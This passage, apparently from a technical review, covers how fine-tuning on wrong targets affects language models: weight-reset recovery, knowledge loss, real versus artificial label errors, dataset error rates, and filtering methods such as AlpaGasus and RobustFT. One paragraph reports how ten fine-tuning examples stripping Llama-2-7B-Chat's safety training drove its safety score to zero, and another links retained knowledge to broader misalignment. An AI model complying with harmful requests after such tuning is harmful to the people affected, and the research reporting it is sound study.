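| 5% | 57.2% | 49.9% | 59.9% | 61.1% |
| 20% | 59.1% | 54.8% | 59.9% | 62.2% |
| 40% | 59.8% | 55.4% | 42.4% | 60.0% |
| 60% | 1.7% | 1.5% | 3.7% | 1.6% |

Resetting 20% of the weights undid about 92% of the total change, because fine-tuning had changed a small share of the weights far more than the rest. Accuracy still rose in all four cases. The researchers base their claim that up to 90% of the updates add no knowledge on this result, so the 90% refers to the size of the changes, not the number of weights. After fine-tuning on 1,920 unknown facts, resetting 40% of the weights raised accuracy to the level reached with 240 examples and no reset.

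Resetting 60% of the weights undid about 99% of the change and reduced accuracy to almost nothing. The base model knew many of these answers, so the reset model had probably stopped answering in the expected form. If so, the model had learned that form through small changes spread over many weights.

Resetting weights is weaker evidence than retraining that knowledge survived, because the restored weights contain the knowledge. They may bring back a fact that the fine-tuned model had lost. The experiment does show that the model could do the task without most of the changes fine-tuning had made.

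### Evidence that some knowledge is lost

Longer fine-tuning seems to do more lasting damage. Zhang, Cao and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2 models on general instructions for up to ten epochs (*Pattern Shifting or Knowledge Losing?*, 2024). They then trained copies from different epochs on ordinary web text to bring back the style of pre-training. They chose passages that a LLaMA model already predicted well, so that the text would teach few new facts. This training restored the early-epoch copies' scores on MMLU and a science test to at least their original level. Late-epoch copies improved but stayed clearly below it.

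The researchers conclude that these later models had lost knowledge. The result is not conclusive, because another kind of retraining might have recovered more, but it agrees with the slow decline that Palit and colleagues still found after subtracting the shared change. In Zheng and colleagues' experiment, recovery also fell from nearly 100% to 96% as training continued. Fine-tuning apparently makes knowledge harder to use at first and damages it more gradually, which is another reason to keep training short.

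We have less evidence about whether knowledge survives training on wrong targets, because most recovery experiments used true targets. In the closest to a direct test, Cho retrained the fully corrupted LLaMA 2 on correct answers, which restored most but not all of its accuracy. Misra and colleagues' models also recovered, but this is weaker evidence because the researchers rewarded correct answers during reinforcement learning.

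### Recoverable does not mean harmless

People who use a model see only its answers, not the knowledge that a probe or further training could reveal. At its worst, Zheng and colleagues' model answered only about one in ten of the original questions correctly, although nearly all the answers were recoverable. Keeping the lowest layers fixed during fine-tuning partly solved the problem, raising accuracy on old tasks from 11% to 44%.

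The same researchers repeated an earlier attack on the safety training of Llama-2-7B-Chat. Fine-tuning on ten examples that recast the model as a completely obedient agent reduced its safety score on harmful requests from 100% to 0%. Fine-tuning on only ten examples of refusals then raised the score to about 99%. However, a developer would have to notice the problem before repairing it, and the model would comply with harmful requests in the meantime.

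Surviving knowledge may even be a sign of broader misalignment. In *Knowingly Wrong*, models gave more misaligned answers on other subjects when they still internally ranked the true fact above the false one by a wider margin.

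## Errors in real datasets and the gains from removing them

Developers can limit the damage from wrong targets by removing them before fine-tuning, but checking the data costs money and can lead them to discard useful examples. The benefit depends on the kind of errors. Most experiments so far have used artificial errors, often random ones, whereas errors in real datasets follow patterns specific to the annotators or models that made them.

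### Real errors are easier to learn

*NoiseBench*, a 2024 benchmark, compares the two directly. The task is to find and classify names in news reports, as in Tänzer and colleagues' experiments. The 5,885 training sentences have one set of correct labels and six flawed sets from experts, crowd workers, automatic methods and GPT-3.5. The researchers fine-tuned XLM-RoBERTa, a pre-trained multilingual model, on each set.

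For comparison, artificial errors were added to the correct labels at similar rates. In the evenly spread version, each wrong label was picked at random from all the other labels. In the matched version, each type of label was replaced with each other type as often as the real annotators had confused them, but on randomly chosen words.

| Source of the labels | Error rate | Real errors | Matched errors | Evenly spread errors |
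|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 5.5% | 89.8 | 93.7 | 93.8 |
| Crowd workers, correct label if any worker gave it | 15.3% | 86.7 | 88.9 | 92.8 |
| Crowd workers, majority vote | 36.6% | 70.5 | 72.4 | 88.4 |
| Lists of known names | 31.3% | 70.8 | 74.5 | 90.0 |
| Rules and other models | 40.4% | 65.9 | 63.1 | 91.7 |
| GPT-3.5 | 45.6% | 62.6 | 68.6 | 89.7 |

The scores are F1, which combines the share of names the model finds with the share of its findings that are correct. With correct labels, the model scored 94.0.

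On average, real errors lowered the score by about 17 points more than evenly spread ones, but by only 2.5 points more than matched ones. Most of the extra harm therefore came from which labels the annotators confused, as the averaging argument predicts. For example, crowd workers mostly overlooked names, and so did the model trained on their majority vote. Which words were mislabeled also seems to matter, because real errors did more harm than matched ones in five of the six sets, even though the matched sets had slightly higher error rates.

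The researchers then extended training to 100 epochs. Models trained on matched errors at first agreed better with the correct labels than with the flawed ones they were training on, and memorized the errors later. Models trained on real errors fitted the wrong labels from the start, presumably because real mistakes contain patterns that a model can learn as readily as those in correct labels.

Pre-training did not prevent this in the one case they tested, a smaller version of BERT trained on the better set of crowd labels. But with Tänzer and colleagues' random errors, pre-training allowed BERT to train for several epochs before memorization began.

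Zhu, Hedderich and colleagues (2022), in *Is BERT Robust to Label Noise?*, found a similar contrast in sorting news by topic. With four topics and 70% of the labels wrong at random, just below the theoretical limit of 75%, BERT's accuracy fell by only about 10%. They also used news in Hausa, a West African language, that simple rules had labelled. One rule assigned the topic "Africa" to any text that mentioned an African country or capital. About half of the rules' labels were wrong, and accuracy fell by up to 35%.

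The difference in accuracy doesn't come only from the type of error, because the Hausa dataset had just 2,045 training examples, compared with 108,000 in the dataset with random errors, and BERT had probably been pre-trained on far less Hausa than English. But Zhu and colleagues also compared the losses on right and wrong labels when training stopped. The loss separated the two well when the errors were random, with an AUROC above 0.9. It separated them much less well when the errors came from the rules, which suggests that BERT was then learning right and wrong labels at similar rates.

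### How common errors are

Estimated error rates for datasets with expert labels are fairly low. *NoiseBench*, which takes its sentences from CoNLL-03, cites error rates of 5% to 7% for that dataset and about 18% for WNUT-17, a named-entity dataset.

Few widely used SFT datasets have verified error rates, partly because an open-ended answer can be partly wrong. In *Fixing It in Post*, Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues (2025) used Llama-3.3-70B to rate nearly all of Tulu-3-SFT-Mix and SmolTalk, two open datasets with about a million examples each. The model rated over 80% of the prompts good or excellent and about 10% poor or very poor. It also scored the answers, but a low score can mean that an answer is unhelpful rather than wrong, so these ratings do not give an error rate.

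Audits of model-written data found many errors. In *Fine-Tuning a 7B Advisor on Free-Tier GPUs* (2025), a language model checked 40 synthetic training answers against outside sources. It found clear factual errors in 11 (27.5%), or 16 (40%) including less certain cases. Because the sample was so small, the true rate could be anywhere from 16% to 55%, and nobody checked the model's judgments by hand. In *OpenCodeReasoning*, Ahmad, Narenthiran and colleagues (2025) tested 445,618 programs that the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 had written for competition problems, and only about 34% passed.

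Errors are also common in test data. *SALUS* (2026) describes a manual review of 200 randomly chosen tasks from BIRD, a benchmark for turning questions into database queries. The review found errors in 68 tasks (34%), and 47 of those still had errors after BIRD's own team had revised the benchmark. Wrong test answers can hide some of the benefit of cleaning the training data, especially if the training and test data contain the same mistakes.

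### Selecting instruction examples

Chen, Li and colleagues (2023), in *AlpaGasus*, tested whether a language model could clean the Alpaca dataset. They asked ChatGPT to rate the accuracy of each of its 52,002 answers from 0 to 5, kept the 9,229 that scored at least 4.5, and fine-tuned LLaMA models on them. Three people compared the 13-billion-parameter version with one trained on the whole dataset. They preferred the model trained on the selected answers for 63 of 160 prompts and the other for 33, with 64 ties.

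The selection itself helped, since models trained on 9,229 random examples did worse. But the 7-billion-parameter model gained at most 1.9 points over random selection on any of four standard benchmarks. On MMLU, it scored 38.8%, compared with 36.9% for random selection and 40.9% for the full dataset.

The filter removed 82% of the data, but not all of the removed answers were necessarily wrong. With a threshold of 4.0, it removed only the lowest-rated quarter, leaving about 39,000 examples, and the resulting model beat the one trained on the full dataset on only two of four sets of prompts. If outright errors had caused most of the harm, this smaller cut should have brought much of the benefit. ChatGPT may also have rated clear or detailed answers higher, so some of the improvement could have come from style.

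Filtering can also change the mix of subjects. Filtering by ChatGPT's ratings removed 88% of the programming examples, and the 7-billion-parameter model showed no advantage in programming. Djuhera and colleagues had the same problem when they selected about 80,000 of the best-rated examples from samples of Tulu and SmolTalk. Requests for information fell to 12% of the examples, from 25% in Tulu and 20% in SmolTalk. Llama-3.1-8B solved 48.8% of programming problems after training on this selection, compared with 50.6% and 52.4% after training on the unfiltered samples.

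The researchers added back 3,000 examples from neglected subjects, some with slightly lower ratings, and the programming score rose to 51.2%. When they applied the revised method to the full datasets, it selected 808,000 examples. Llama-3.1-8B averaged 51.6% across 14 tests after training on these, compared with 51.4% after training on SmolTalk and 50.3% on Tulu. The main benefit over SmolTalk was that the new dataset was 27% smaller.

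### Filtering solutions by correctness

Developers can often check whether a solution to a mathematics or programming problem is right, and many discard those that are wrong. In *OpenThoughts*, Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025) tested whether this helps. They had DeepSeek-R1 write 63,200 solutions to mathematics problems, applied various filters, and fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 31,600 of the remaining solutions. The fine-tuned model averaged 61.4% on mathematics tests when trained on solutions that a GPT model had judged correct, 64.8% when trained on a random half of all the solutions, and 65.6% when trained on all 63,200.

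The random half is the fairer comparison because it contains the same number of examples as the filtered set. The judge may have made mistakes, and it may have rejected more solutions to difficult problems. In programming and science, some filters did slightly better than random selection, but none clearly beat training on everything. Guha and colleagues therefore did not filter answers when building their final dataset of 1.2 million examples.

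Other choices mattered more. Selecting problems that a language model rated as difficult or answered at length raised average scores by 4% in mathematics and 6% in programming compared with random selection. Generating the mathematics solutions with QwQ-32B instead of DeepSeek-R1 raised the mathematics score from 64.8% to 71.6%, although QwQ-32B was the weaker model on several tests.

The programs in *OpenCodeReasoning* show how difficulty can reverse the apparent effect of correctness. Ahmad and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on three versions of the data:

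| Training solutions | Number | LiveCodeBench | CodeContests |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 445,618 | 54.1% | 16.6% |
| Only those that passed the tests | 151,251 | 47.0% | 15.3% |
| Only those that failed | 151,251 | 52.3% | 15.5% |

Fine-tuning on wrong solutions led to a score more than five points higher on LiveCodeBench, a test of competition programming, than fine-tuning on correct ones. The wrong solutions came from harder problems, so the two sets differed in difficulty as well as correctness. A wrong program may also follow mostly sound reasoning, as in Chandra and colleagues' mathematics solutions. Isolating the effect of correctness would require comparing right and wrong solutions to the same problems.

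### Detecting and replacing wrong targets

An alternative to discarding a suspect example is to give it a new target. Luo, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *ROBUSTFT*, proposed a method that uses the model itself to do this:

1. The model answers every training question directly.
2. It answers again by reasoning step by step, criticizing its reasoning and revising it.
3. A checker compares both answers with the original target. If they are consistent, the example counts as reliable, and otherwise as suspect.
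4. For each suspect question, the method finds the most similar reliable examples, three by default, and puts them in the prompt. The model then answers once more.
5. A reviewing step compares this answer with the reasoned one and writes a new target.
6. The method keeps the half of the suspect examples on which the model was most confident in step 4, and fine-tunes the model on these and the reliable examples.

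The method measures confidence by the average loss per token of the model's own answer. This loss is 0.11 if each token had a probability of 0.9 and 0.69 if each had a probability of 0.5, so the method would keep the first answer over the second.

Luo and colleagues tested RobustFT with 30%, 50% and 70% of the training targets wrong. The scores below are for Llama-3.1-8B, with the three error rates in that order:

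| Test | Before fine-tuning | Ordinary fine-tuning | RobustFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 65.3 | 59.5, 47.5, 37.3 | 68.2, 68.0, 67.6 |
| ARC (science) | 82.7 | 70.7, 61.7, 47.5 | 84.9, 84.7, 84.1 |
| PubMedQA (medical research) | 72.0 | 66.4, 36.7, 32.8 | 75.8, 75.6, 75.0 |
| DROP (reading and arithmetic) | 87.2 | 85.3, 78.6, 66.4 | 90.3, 88.5, 87.9 |
| FPB (financial news) | 75.5 | 79.7, 58.4, 34.9 | 84.4, 80.5, 76.2 |

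The last figure for FPB is uncertain because the paper gives it as 76.2 in one table and 73.2 in another. If 73.2 is correct, the model scored lower with RobustFT than it did before fine-tuning.

The paper's headline figure is an 8.9% drop in performance when 30% of the fine-tuning targets are wrong. This is the relative fall in MMLU score from 65.3 for the original model to 59.5 after fine-tuning, or 5.8 percentage points. Because the comparison doesn't include a model fine-tuned on correct targets, it doesn't show how much of the loss the errors caused. On FPB, fine-tuning with the same error rate raised the score by 4.2 points.

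The losses at higher error rates are much larger than in Cho's experiments, where LLaMA 2's MMLU score fell only about six points when 75% of its targets were wrong. Even if the wrong answers had been spread evenly over MMLU's three wrong options, the averaging argument would not predict such a collapse at a 50% error rate.

Larger models were not more robust. With 70% of the targets wrong, ordinary fine-tuning lowered MMLU scores by 16.6 points for Llama-3.2-3B, 28.0 for Llama-3.1-8B and 30.0 for Gemma-2-9B. But all three ended between 37% and 41%, so the larger models lost more mainly because they started higher. The comparison is also limited because the range of sizes is narrow and Gemma belongs to a different family.

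RobustFT's own scores hardly depended on the error rate in most of the tests. This is a strength, but it also suggests that the method learns little from targets that contradict the model's own answers. A correct target that contradicts the model's answer looks just as suspect as a wrong one, and the model generates the replacement. The check against the original targets was still essential. Without it, the MMLU score at a 30% error rate fell from 68.2 to 65.3, the same as before fine-tuning. Leaving out the reviewing step lowered the score by only 0.2 points.

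A later method, *ReSURE* (2025), tries to limit the influence of unreliable targets in conversations during training. As researchers added poorer data to the training set, its score on an extended version of MT-Bench rose from 6.64 to 6.77, while a standard method's score fell from 6.64 to 5.74. The researchers compared ReSURE with other ways of training on conversations but not with RobustFT, so the result does not show that it is better than RobustFT.

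### When cleaning is worth its cost

If errors are random and not too frequent, stopping training early may be enough. Zhu and colleagues used validation data with the same kinds of error as the training data to decide when to stop, so they needed no correct labels. With random errors, none of four special methods for handling wrong labels raised accuracy by as much as 4% over early stopping.

Early stopping helps much less than cleaning when errors follow a pattern. Averaged over the six flawed sets in *NoiseBench*, stopping at the ideal point raised the F1 score only from 74.4 to 75.1. Removing every sentence with a wrong label raised it to 84.7, although this left as few as 38% of the sentences. But this removal required the correct labels, and the best automatic method tested reached 76.0.

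A small amount of careful annotation helped more. The researchers trained the model on all the flawed labels, then for five more epochs on 100 correctly labelled sentences. This raised the average to 80.8, an increase of more than half the gain from removing every error.

When errors cluster on difficult cases, correcting them can be much better than deleting the affected examples. Removing the sentences that experts had mislabelled raised the score only from 89.8 to 90.3, whereas training on corrected labels raised it to 94.0. The deleted sentences were probably among the most useful for the model to learn from. For the same reason, writing a new solution to a hard mathematics problem is likely to help more than filtering the problem out.

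Automatic cleaning is least reliable for misconceptions that the checking model shares. RobustFT would accept a false target if the model gave the same false answer, and a separate judge can make the same mistake. Checking against an outside source takes more work, but it is most worthwhile for these errors, because more data from the same source would only repeat them.
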